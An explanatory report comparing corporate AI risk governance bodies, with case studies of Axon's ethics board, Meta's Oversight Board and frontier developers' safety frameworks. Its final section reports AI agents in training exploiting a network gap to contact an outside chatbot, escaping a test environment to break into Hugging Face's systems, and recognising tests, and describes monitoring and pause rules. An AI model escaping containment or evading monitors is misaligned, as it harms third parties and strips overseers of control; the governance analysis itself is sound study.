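# Comparing corporate risk governance tools for AI: ethics boards, safety teams, board risk committees and audits

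## The bodies that govern AI risk inside a company

A company that builds or uses artificial intelligence must repeatedly decide whether a system is safe enough to train further, use in-house or release. An ethics board, a safety team, a risk committee of the board of directors, an internal audit function and external auditors can all have a say in these decisions. Their powers differ widely, and only some of them can stop the company from going ahead.

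The stakes are highest at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies test whether their models pose dangers such as helping people make biological weapons, hacking skillfully or acting outside human control. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangers they test for and explains what they will do when a model crosses a threshold.

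### Managing risks and governing them

Risk management means finding dangers and reducing them. Risk governance is the set of rules for who makes decisions about a risk, who checks those decisions and who answers for them. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) summarize governance as "who does what" and "who verifies how it is done".

They also give a fictional rule that illustrates the difference between risk management and governance. Once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the developer must keep its computer security at a stated level, so that the chance of large economic damage stays under 1% a year. Risk management includes choosing the benchmark, estimating the damage and securing the servers. Governance determines who runs the test, who may dismiss a high score as a fluke, who signs off the security, and who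 could lose their job if the model ships without it. A company can do the technical work well without having settled any of these governance questions.

The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models makes a similar distinction. A company decides whether to go ahead with a model under one commitment and must name the people responsible for that decision under another. In the list of commitments in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, numbers 2 to 6 cover identifying risks, analysing them, judging whether they are acceptable and reducing them, while number 8 covers responsibility. The full text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also requires that, at larger companies, the executive who monitors the risks does not also run research or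 product development.

Good tests do not make up for bad governance, because a test can show that a model is dangerous but not whether anyone with authority will read the result. Campos and colleagues point out that staff at every level have reasons to pass good news upwards, so senior managers may receive only a small fraction of what they need to know. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) observe in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that model testing largely does not cover organisational failures of this kind.

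### The five bodies

An ethics board is a committee that a company sets up to judge the ethical and societal effects of its AI, and usually to advise on them. It might consider, for instance, whether the company should sell face recognition to police forces. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) gives Microsoft's Aether Committee as an example. An ethics board is separate from the board of directors, which has legal authority over the company and its chief executive. Directors can replace the chief executive, block a partnership or create an ethics board. The ethics board has only the powers it is given. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) treats whether an ethics board's decisions should bind the company as one of five open design choices, along with its responsibilities, legal structure, membership and resources.

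A safety team consists of employees who test AI systems for danger, build safeguards and advise on releases or approve them. Before a launch, its members might spend two weeks trying to get the model to plan a cyberattack and then report how far it got. Some teams cover only some risks. The Preparedness team that OpenAI announced in 2023, for example, dealt only with catastrophic ones.

A board risk committee is a group of directors who oversee risk on behalf of the whole board. Banks often have one. Other listed companies tend to leave the job to the audit committee, which US law has required them to have since 2002. Some AI companies have included a board risk committee in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these frameworks, quotes one that gives the final decision to the board or its risk management committee. That framework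 scored 90% for oversight by directors. It scored 10% for the use of external auditors because it mentions outside "stakeholders" but no independent review.

Internal audit is an in-house function that checks whether the company's risk controls work and reports to the board of directors. Its staff might sit in on meetings, interview engineers and read documents to find out whether the company followed its safety framework before the last release. Schuett (2024) warns in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that engineers often use "internal audit" more loosely, for any audit by insiders. A developer whose researchers review their own model has done an internal audit in that loose sense, but may have no internal audit function.

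In an external audit, an outside organisation checks a company's systems, practices or claims against a stated standard. For example, an accounting firm checks a company's financial statements against accounting rules. Most outside scrutiny of AI so far has consisted of tests of particular models. Gomez and colleagues mention METR, a research organisation that tests for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research, which tests for scheming and deception, and Irregular, which tests hacking skills. Whether such testing counts as auditing is debatable, and METR does not regard itself as an auditor.

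### The three lines model

Companies in many industries assign these roles using the three lines model. The first line is the people who build and run the product, and they are responsible for its risks. The second line is risk specialists, who both help and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of both and reports to the board of directors.

Nobody is sure where the scheme came from; Schuett mentions theories that it began in the military, in sport or in quality control. It spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when bank regulators began to recommend it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains the best-known version. In a 2020 paper, the IIA cautions that the lines stand for roles, not departments. One team, or even one person, can hold both first-line and second-line roles, and all three lines work at the same time.

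The current text of the Three Lines Model, dated 8 July 2026, is one of the IIA's *Statements of Position* and is written mainly for boards of directors. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the revision kept the core structure. The new wording gives the second line the job of "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". The risk writer Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, objects that this description fits half the company. An information security department, for example, runs its own controls and also advises other departments on theirs, so it belongs in two lines at once.

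Safety teams at AI companies may do both second-line work, such as testing a model and arguing with the people who want to ship it, and first-line work, such as building the filter that blocks dangerous requests. A team that builds the filter is a poor judge of whether it is any good. In 2022, Schuett advised companies against giving second-line duties to technical safety teams, arguing that such teams rarely saw risk management as their job. That advice is now dated, because Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023 that cannot work without somebody to run the tests. But second-line staff still support management's decisions, so according to the IIA they are never fully independent of management, whoever they report to.

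The other bodies vary in how well they fit:

- Internal audit fits exactly, because it is the third line.
- A board risk committee sits above all three lines and receives their reports. The IIA concedes in a footnote that directors are logically a line of their own, and declines to number them to avoid confusion.
- External auditors stand outside the company and add to what internal audit provides. Some writers on banking have proposed counting them, together with regulators, as a fourth line.
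- An ethics board fits worst. Schuett suggests that an independent one could take on third-line work, but the third line checks whether controls work, while an ethics board usually debates whether the company should be doing the thing at all.

An ethics board with real power is even less suited to the internal audit role. Under the IIA's rules, internal auditors stay independent by not making management decisions or vouching for work they were recently responsible for. An ethics board that can veto products makes management decisions, so someone else has to check them.

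In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal auditors, 75% said that their organisation followed the three lines model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say that it creates false security, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", and that second-line specialists may not notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. The model is useful for setting out who is supposed to do what, but filling every role does not show that a company is safe.

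### Advice, decisions and assurance

What these bodies produce comes in three kinds, and much of the confusion about them comes from taking one kind for another.

When an ethics board recommends against a product, it is giving advice, which the company may ignore even if the recommendation was unanimous and reported in the press.

A binding decision changes what the company does. The most important binding decisions here use stop power, the authority to delay or block a training run, internal use or a release. Campos and colleagues want to separate the people who make such decisions from the people who advise on them. Their chief risk officer, the executive in charge of the risk process, challenges the managers who own the risks but owns none of them. An adviser who also owned risks would face the same deadlines as everyone else.

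Assurance is a statement, backed by evidence, that controls are adequate, made by someone who is not responsible for the work. Unlike advice, it needs criteria to measure against. Schuett's article on internal audit distinguishes assurance from ordinary reporting. The chief risk officer tells the directors how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that assessment. A damning audit report changes a release only if someone with the power to stop it acts on the report.

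If outside testing by METR finds that a model cannot copy itself to another server, the company learns something about that model, but not whether its own staff would have held back a model that could. Gomez and colleagues find little evidence that assurance at frontier developers covers governance, internal controls or compliance with the company's own safety framework.

### Six questions for every body

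The names on an organisation chart reveal little about any of this. Six questions get further.

1. What can it see? Gomez and colleagues sort the information that auditors might receive into structural (policies, organisation charts), procedural (internal reports, designs of controls), operational (interviews, incident records) and technical (logs, code, test results). Someone who sees only policies and charts can tell that a rule exists, but not that anyone follows it.
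2. Whom does it answer to? A safety team under the head of product has to take bad news to the person whose launch it spoils. For this reason the IIA leaves the hiring and firing of the chief auditor to the board of directors, and wants the two to meet without management in the room.
3. What can it stop? The answer may be a release, a training run, both or nothing. It also matters whether the body can act alone or has to persuade someone first.
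4. How fast does it act? Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. At that pace about three releases go by between one annual audit and the next.
5. Who pays for it? Money is only part of this. The EU code lists staff, funds, access to information and computing power as the resources that a company must provide. A safety team without computing power cannot run its tests, whatever its charter promises.
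6. Who can dissolve it? An executive who set up a committee can often shut it down. Even directors are less secure than their legal position implies: in 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of them then had to resign after criticism from inside the company and a public outcry.

A body can do well on one of these questions and poorly on the others. Internal auditors may see nearly everything a company does without having the power to stop any of it. Directors can block almost anything, but most work part-time and rely on executives to tell them what is going on.

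### One release decision

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Friday. On Tuesday, a test shows it breaking into simulated hospital networks slightly more often than the safety framework allows. The head of product thinks the test is faulty and wants to launch on time.

The safety team would rerun the test and recommend a delay, or refuse approval if the framework gives it the power to stop a release. The ethics board, if consulted by Friday, would advise on whether it is fair to expose hospitals to this risk to meet a launch date. The board risk committee would hear both sides and could tell the chief executive to hold the release. Internal audit would stay neutral that week and later check whether everyone had followed the framework, then report to the directors. External auditors, if their contract gave them access in time, would examine the test and state whether the company's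 safety claim was justified.

Most of this depends on escalation, which means passing an unresolved concern to someone with more authority. If the head of the safety team tells only the head of product, who overrules the objection, the company releases the model on Friday. The directors and the ethics board hear nothing beforehand, and the auditors find the test result months later, if at all.

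## Ethics boards: design, powers and record

In the hospital example, the ethics board had a say only if someone at the company consulted it before Friday. Most ethics boards depend on the company in this way. The company decides when to tell them about a product and which documents to share, and it can ignore their advice. A company can set up a stronger board, as Meta has done for a narrow class of decisions.

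Schuett and colleagues break the design of an ethics board down into five choices, but have limited expectations of any of them. In their view, other parts of a company could do everything an ethics board does. The board adds a layer of defence behind safety teams, auditors and directors, and they think most of its value depends on whether its members are able and willing to do the job.

### Choosing the job

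Schuett and colleagues list six jobs that a company can give an ethics board, separately or in combination: advising the board of directors, overseeing the release of models and research, helping to assess risks, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting the company's ethics principles, and acting as a contact point for whistleblowers.

An ethics board can address risk most directly by overseeing releases, because the company can still hold back a faulty or easily misused model at that point. The ethics board might write the general release policy. For example, it could require the company to offer a powerful model only through an online interface, where staff can check who the customers are, and never as a download. It could also ask for a staged release, in which the company releases a smaller version first and the larger one only if nobody seriously misuses the first. OpenAI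 popularised this approach with GPT-2, an early language model. Alternatively, the ethics board could review each model before launch. This requires members who can read a test report critically, and it achieves little if the company is free to launch regardless.

An ethics board that advises the board of directors can address decisions made long before any release, such as what to research, how hard to push sales, whether to work with the military and which investors to accept. New investors who care mainly about profit can pull a company away from safety for years, and nobody can detect that by testing a finished model. But the directors have to want the advice and receive it. Schuett and colleagues think an ethics board is more likely to succeed if it communicates directly with the directors, ideally with a board risk committee.

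Each of the remaining jobs has a drawback. If an ethics board double-checks risk assessments, the people who write them may take less care, and a quick check by part-time members will not compensate for that. Reviewing the company's risk management adds a lot only if the company has no internal audit function, and most ethics board members lack the expertise for it. Interpreting principles can matter more than it sounds. "Be socially beneficial", which was among Google's AI principles in 2023, rules out nothing until somebody decides that a particular model violates it. Such a ruling has more force if the principles are public, because outsiders can then complain when the company ignores it.

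An engineer whose boss threatens to fire them for reporting a flaw may trust an ethics board more than anyone in management. The ethics board could take the case to the directors or tell the engineer where to get legal help. Schuett and colleagues call this role in whistleblowing very promising but warn that it could easily make things worse.

### Inside or outside the company

An ethics board can be internal, made up of company employees, or external, made up of outsiders. The outsiders may have individual contracts with the company or work through a separate legal entity, such as a non-profit, that contracts with the company.

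Board members who are employees can find things out more easily than outsiders, because they know whom to ask and how the company really works. But senior managers can disband an internal committee at any time, and a member who argues against a profitable product may be passed over for promotion. It is also hard to make an internal committee's decisions legally binding, because a company cannot sue itself. Outsiders are freer to object, and a contract can oblige the company to follow their decisions, but they know only what is public and what the company tells them.

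Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to set up a strong external ethics board, because it would limit what the company could do. Even a binding contract might not stop a company from overriding the ethics board. If the company releases a model against the ethics board's decision, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract, and a company with a very profitable model might decide to pay damages.

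Some arrangements reduce the trade-off. Outside members can sit in on research meetings, or the ethics board can ask an engineer to explain a test result. Microsoft's internal Aether Committee regularly invites engineers to its working groups.

### Picking the members

An ethics board can fail quickly because of who is appointed to it, as Google's did in 2019. Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, which was to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions. Two of the appointments were controversial, and employees petitioned Google to remove those members. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google shut the council down about a week after announcing it, before it could advise on anything.

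Schuett and colleagues suggest leaving the first appointments to a formation committee with enough time and expertise to vet people. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on disputes over posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. If the company also makes later appointments, it can slowly fill the ethics board with friendlier people, so it is safer to let the members choose their successors. A company should also be able to remove a member for breaking a code of conduct, but not for a vote it dislikes.

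Most ethics boards have between 10 and 20 members. A larger board can take more cases and bring in a wider range of people, including some from the groups a product is most likely to harm, but its members find it harder to agree. On a small board, a single member with a conflict of interest can change the outcome.

Ethics board members need enough time to follow a company's work, but paying them well for that time can make them less willing to challenge the company. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, held two official meetings a year with its ethics board, with some contact in between. It paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting attended. No member's livelihood depended on the resulting $15,000, but two meetings a year were too few to follow a product closely. Members of Meta's Oversight Board work part-time for a reported six-figure salary, which gives them time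 to study cases properly but also means they have more income to lose. Kate Klonick, a law professor who chronicled the board's creation, argues in Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* that for many members the job is "just a very nice paycheck", which makes them less willing to push back.

### Votes, notice and money

Meeting and voting rules can determine whether an ethics board is able to act in time on an urgent problem. The bylaws of Meta's Oversight Board require eight weeks' notice for a meeting in person and two days' notice for a remote one, except in an imminent emergency. Suppose the ethics board in the hospital example had the same rules and heard of the test result on Tuesday, three days before the launch. Eight weeks' notice would be too long, but with two days' notice the members could meet on Thursday, provided they could call the meeting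 themselves. If only the company could call it, the head of product could wait until Monday, after the launch. A high quorum can also prevent the board from objecting, because if too few members attend, it cannot vote and the launch goes ahead.

The most important design choice is whether an ethics board's decisions bind the company, and there are options between pure advice and an absolute veto. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a contract could let the board of directors override the ethics board, but only by the same majority that the ethics board had reached. If nine of the ethics board's twelve members opposed a release, three-quarters of the directors would have to vote for it. An ethics board with no legal power can still publish its advice, and its members can resign. Employees may support its position with an open letter, and shareholders can support it too.

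An ethics board can cost anywhere from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars. Schuett and colleagues put the annual budget of Meta's Oversight Board at $20 million in 2023. Meta pays several years in advance through a trust, so it cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the current budget. A board that must request company funding every year is easier to pressure.

Information is harder to secure by contract. A company can withhold a document, send it late, or bury the important finding in a long one, perhaps unintentionally. Schuett and colleagues advise ethics boards to cross-check what they hear, since managers tend to describe things too favorably and whistleblowers too negatively. They expect internal and external auditors to provide the most objective information, which gives an ethics board a practical reason to want both. The board can also hire its own experts, though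 a second audit of the same model adds little if the company has already paid for a good one.

### How a case stalled at Axon

Axon's ethics board had some early success. In 2019 it advised the company not to put face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members recalled once seeing their influence in some of Axon's decisions.

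In 2022 Axon brought its ethics board a proposal for a small pilot of drones carrying Tasers, with tight limits on when the police could use them. The members voted 8 to 4 against the pilot, according to a letter quoted by AI News. (That makes twelve members, although Schuett and colleagues count eleven.) A few weeks later, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much bigger plan to place Taser drones in schools and other likely targets and surround those places with cameras streaming live video. Fortune (2022) reported that the drone could ram an attacker if the Taser failed to stop them.

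The ethics board knew that the announcement was coming. "I begged Rick not to go public", its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (2023), adding that Axon's operating principles required the company to consult the members first. Rick Smith announced the project anyway. He argued in an interview that the drones could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). On 6 June nine of the twelve members announced their resignation, and Axon halted the project at about the same time.

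The process broke down wherever it depended on Axon's goodwill. Axon had referred the pilot to its ethics board but not the school plan, which only its own promise obliged it to refer. The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) accuses the company of bypassing that commitment. The members had studied a different and much smaller proposal, so they had no proper chance to examine the new one before Smith made it public. Nor did Axon have to follow their advice. The nine accepted this in their resignation letter, which says they had joined knowing they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They could not accept Axon rushing ahead while they were asking it to wait.

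Later in 2022, Axon announced a new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, with eleven members in the United States and seven in Britain, to give feedback on a limited number of products. The Markup reported that by September 2023 Axon had also bought a maker of military drones.

### Three kinds of ethics board

Axon's ethics board was an external advisory body. Microsoft's Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) Committee is an internal advisory body, and Meta's Oversight Board is an external body with some binding powers.

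| | Axon's ethics board, until 2022 | Microsoft's Aether Committee | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 12 outsiders | 20 insiders | 21 outsiders |
| How it gets cases | From the company | From inside the company | From users' appeals and from Meta |
| What it can decide | Nothing; it advises | Nothing; it advises | Whether a post stays up; on policy it only advises |
| Who pays | The company, per year and per meeting | The company | A trust that Meta has funded to 2027 |
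| Who can end it | The company, or the members by resigning | The company | Meta, by not renewing the money |

Aether probably has the best access of these bodies and the least independence. It advises Microsoft's leadership in private, so outsiders can't easily tell how often its advice changed a decision. Internal committees can still be useful. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, though the main source for that account is DeepMind itself.

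None of the three can stop a company from releasing an AI model. The apparent exception, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, is a committee of directors and gets its authority from theirs. Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's, and Meta gave it power over individual posts, each worth almost nothing to the company. A frontier developer that gave outsiders the same power over releases would give them control of its main source of income, and the law may limit how much of that power it could give away.

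### What Meta's Oversight Board can make Meta do

The Oversight Board has a large advantage over Axon's board because Meta cannot keep a subject from it by not asking. Users who have exhausted Meta's appeals process can bring cases themselves, and the Oversight Board chooses which to hear. Its *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024) states that the board's rulings bind Meta unless carrying them out could break the law. In the September 2026 case *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the board ruled that a deepfake of a British local politician was hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision to leave the video up.

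By December 2025 the Oversight Board had published only a little over 200 decisions in five years, about 40 a year, for platforms where people post billions of items a day. Platformer reports that some decisions took most of a year, even when the post had credibly incited political violence. A faster track takes 30 days. The co-chair, Paolo Carozza, told Platformer that it was "a little bit of a fiction" to see individual rulings as very meaningful. He thinks they matter when the Oversight Board uses them to press for wider changes.

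It does that through recommendations, and these do not bind Meta. The company only has to answer them in public within 60 days. How many it accepts depends on who is counting and what they count:

- In the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, its five-year report from December 2025, Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations.
- The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives 74% of 317, but that includes recommendations still in progress and those that Meta describes as work it already does.
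- Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives 80% of the 326 recommendations that Meta had answered by the end of 2025. This counts every recommendation that Meta promised to implement or to explore the feasibility of implementing.

Meta concedes little when it promises to look into a recommendation, and even when it marks one "complete", it may not have done what the Oversight Board asked. The Board recommended that Meta give researchers quick access to its Content Library, a tool for studying public posts that replaced CrowdTangle. To meet the recommendation, Meta had to give the Board a full list of the researchers and organisations that had used CrowdTangle, and show that it had admitted at least 75% of them to the new tool within three weeks. In the appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta describes a new application portal, declines to share the list on privacy grounds,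 and marks the recommendation as implemented in part and complete. In another recommendation, the Board asked for a survey in which at least 75% of researchers found the new tool good enough for their work. Meta marked that one complete too, citing its contacts with users and a public log of changes. Meta marks 21 of the appendix's 89 entries as complete.

Some of the Oversight Board's recommendations led to measurable changes. The Board made 32 recommendations about cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users extra reviews before Meta removed their posts and had let harmful posts stay up for weeks or months. Meta later reported that the time to resolve 90% of the tasks in the review queues fell by 96% in the first half of 2023 compared with the previous six months. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports for Meta that over one year the share of users told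 about removals after government reports rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. These are Meta's own figures, but they describe changes in how its platforms work, and most ethics boards cannot point to changes like these.

The Oversight Board also has limited access, since it relies on Meta to answer its questions, and it admits that it never gets as much access as it would like. The public learned of Meta's cross-check program from a whistleblower.

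The Oversight Board and Meta have been discussing a recommendation on elections for three years. After Brazil's 2022 presidential election, the Board reviewed a case about a general's speech and asked Meta to create a framework for evaluating its own election work and to publish the results. In June 2025 Meta replied that it had built one, with eight "pillars". The Board welcomed this but noted that it had not yet seen the framework in use. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for removing an account of the No Kings protest movement before the US midterms and for wrongly restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. It added that Meta still published only counts of activity, such as the number of accounts removed, and no metrics on whether its election work was effective.

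In January 2025 Meta bypassed the Oversight Board in its largest decision of recent years, ending its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosening its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Platformer reports that the announcement took the Oversight Board by surprise, and that it at first welcomed the plan to revise fact-checking. It did not object until April, when the new rules had been in force for three months. Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) quotes its complaint that Meta had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". The Oversight Board made 17 non-binding recommendations, including that Meta assess the harm the changes might do.

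Outside assessments of Meta's Oversight Board are lukewarm. Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Dawn that moderation on Meta's platforms had got worse since the board began, and that real oversight would have to be much bigger and faster and have the power to change how the platforms work. Klonick gave the board a reluctant C, but would still have set it up. Campaigners with a complaint used to need to know somebody at Facebook, and the board now gives them a public place to take it, which is a real gain even though it is not control over what Meta does.

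### Measuring the effect of advice

It is hard to measure how much harm any ethics board has prevented, because nobody knows what the company would have done without it. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Stanford University, where the Ethics and Society Review examines research proposals before certain programmes release grant money. Applicants describe how their project might harm society and what they will do about it, then work through their answers with a panel of academics.

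In *Ethics and society review*, Bernstein and colleagues (2021) studied the first year of this process with an AI grant programme. The panel reviewed 41 proposals, and 58% of the researchers who answered a survey said that the review had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, with a 95% confidence interval from 37% to 77%. The result is also self-reported, and grant applicants have reason to speak well of the process. Changing a project's design also does not necessarily make it safer.

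Still, if the figure is even roughly right, the review did better than most corporate ethics boards can claim, and its timing and incentives plausibly explain why. Applicants had to complete it to get the money, and it came before anyone had built anything, when plans are easy to change. Axon's ethics board met neither condition in 2022. Smith could go ahead without the board, and once the announcement was made, retreating meant public embarrassment.

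A company could copy this fairly easily by withholding staff or computing power from a project until the ethics board had reviewed the plan. The review would be required, but the company could still reject the board's advice.

### Is it ethics washing?

Ethics washing means using principles or an ethics board as publicity while carrying on as before. Much in the record supports the charge that companies do this. Famous members can lend prestige to an ethics board that has no power. Axon replaced the ethics board members who had resigned with a council that looks at only some of its products. According to Platformer, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, once saw the Oversight Board as protection from heavy regulation, and has needed it less now that Donald Trump, a friendlier president, is in office. If so, part of the board's influence came from Meta's fear of government action.

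The main reply is that advice has changed products. Axon kept face recognition off its body cameras. On the Oversight Board's advice, Meta stopped treating an Iranian protest slogan against Ali Khamenei, then the country's supreme leader, as a threat of violence, which let people post words that it had been removing. Instagram posts with the slogan then rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts, though that figure has no comparison group and protests alone can increase the number of such posts.

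An ethics board's influence is better judged by what the company gave up than by how many changes it made. Axon gave up a product that it could have sold to police forces, which is hard to dismiss as publicity. Meta has mostly made concessions that mattered little to its business. Platformer suggests that the Oversight Board has done the most good in the parts of the world where Meta's leaders care the least. The overhaul of January 2025 fits that pattern, because the stakes for Meta were high and it did not consult the board. The charge that ethics boards are just publicity is therefore unfair to them as a group, but it is reasonable to suspect any particular board until it can point to something significant that the company gave up on its advice.

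The other reply is that members can resign in public, which hurts the company even when it has no obligations to them. This seems to have worked at Axon, although other people were also criticizing the drone plan, so the resignations may not have been solely responsible. But members can resign only once, so the nine who left were no longer on the board to object when Axon bought the drone maker. The risk of losing them had also not stopped Smith from announcing the plan.

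## Safety teams: what they check and what they can stop

A safety team works on the model itself, often long before outsiders know it exists, whereas an ethics board hears about a model when the company decides to tell it. The safety team therefore usually knows more about the dangers than anyone else with a say in the release, but its formal power is much more limited. At the leading developers, safety staff can pause some activities during training, but they mostly make recommendations about releases, and senior executives decide.

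### Setting the thresholds

Safety teams start with threat modelling, which means describing step by step how a model could lead to serious harm. If a team is worried that criminals will use a model to break into large companies, it splits the crime into steps, such as finding a weakness in the victim's software, writing a program that exploits it and getting that program to run. Then it estimates how much a model could help with each step. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts to find out which hacking task a model would have to complete before a gang's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rose by ten percentage points. The team would then test models on that task and use a pass as the threshold.

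The company also has to decide how much risk it will accept. That decision and the capability threshold together determine the minimum strength of its safeguards. Campos and colleagues add that few safeguards work against the worst risks, so a developer often has to limit the model's capabilities instead. A team can do nearly all of this before the final training run, leaving only measurement and a search for surprises for the hectic weeks before launch.

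OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, has three tiers of hacking ability. A model reaches the top tier if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. Severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. The safety team has to argue over the probability estimates behind the tiers, but the published framework leaves those estimates out.

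The safety team does not control the thresholds, though. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its internal safety leaders, can propose changes to the framework, but so can the general counsel and other executives. The legal department runs the process, and directors see the important changes. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also says OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, and to announce the adjustment.

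### Testing a model in training

During training, the team tests unfinished versions of the model. Many of the tests are automated, because models now improve too often for experts to examine every version by hand. A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks a skill, since better prompts or tools might bring it out. OpenAI therefore treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model was.

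OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses a further problem with tests of a model's behaviour, as opposed to its capabilities: the model may realise that it is being tested. OpenAI also monitors models during training and use, and stress-tests them with audits designed to provoke bad behaviour. The staff who do this work see raw logs, odd episodes and results that were nearly bad enough to report. Directors and outsiders mostly get a summary, often only of the finished model.

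Safety staff have their clearest power to stop work at this stage. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an automated monitor pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, apparently without asking an executive first.

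It has not always worked that fast. On 20 September 2026 an AI agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of OpenAI's safety measures, reports that the monitor caught the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, the staff missed it by a wide margin. OpenAI's central control system still needs a person to give the order, but it can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving it.

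A safety team with the power to pause a run may not know that there is a reason to use it, so that power also depends on which models the company monitors. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

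### Safeguards and the written argument

If a model crosses a threshold, the team has to show that safeguards can contain the danger. These safeguards might include filters that block requests for help with biological weapons, or limits on who can use the model. OpenAI, for example, planned to offer its Astra model's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers first and to expand access for defensive work later. Under OpenAI's rules, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, because it could do damage even if it is never released.

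The team then writes up the evidence. At OpenAI, a Capabilities Report covers whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report covers how the protections work and how well they held up in tests. The company must also document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. This is useful because directors can then check whether those conditions have arisen. For example, if the argument for releasing a model depends on a filter that catches nearly all hacking requests, a director who knows this can ask every month whether the filter still does.

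Other dangerous industries use a stricter document called a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so for now the documents are less rigorous than those for an aircraft or a reactor. Whoever writes one knows which tests the team dropped for lack of time and which results colleagues disputed, but more senior readers know this only if the writer includes it.

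### Who makes the final decision

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reads both reports, judges how much risk remains and recommends approval, more testing or stronger protections. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of directors oversees these decisions. The rules forbid releasing a model whose remaining risk is too high, but the leaders who want to release it also make the final judgment about that risk, which weakens the rule considerably.

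In the hospital example, a test score slightly over the limit would not settle the matter at OpenAI. The company makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the test is, so the head of product could legitimately argue that the test was faulty. This flexibility is reasonable because tests of AI models are often faulty, but it makes the outcome depend on who makes the decision and how much they want to launch on Friday.

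By November 2026 OpenAI also required a safety review before employees could use a new model for ordinary work. A model at this stage can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so it could do harm months before any customer sees it. The team replays records of past coding sessions to see how the new model would have behaved. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, which is weaker than a requirement that it approve them.

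Other developers divide the decision differently. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made it together. They had to share it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors, before going ahead. This gave one safety official a real share of the decision, but from October 2024 that official was Jared Kaplan, who was also Anthropic's chief science officer and so had research plans to protect. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left approval of its response plans to internal councils, such as an AGI Safety Council, so outsiders could not easily tell who would have to say no.

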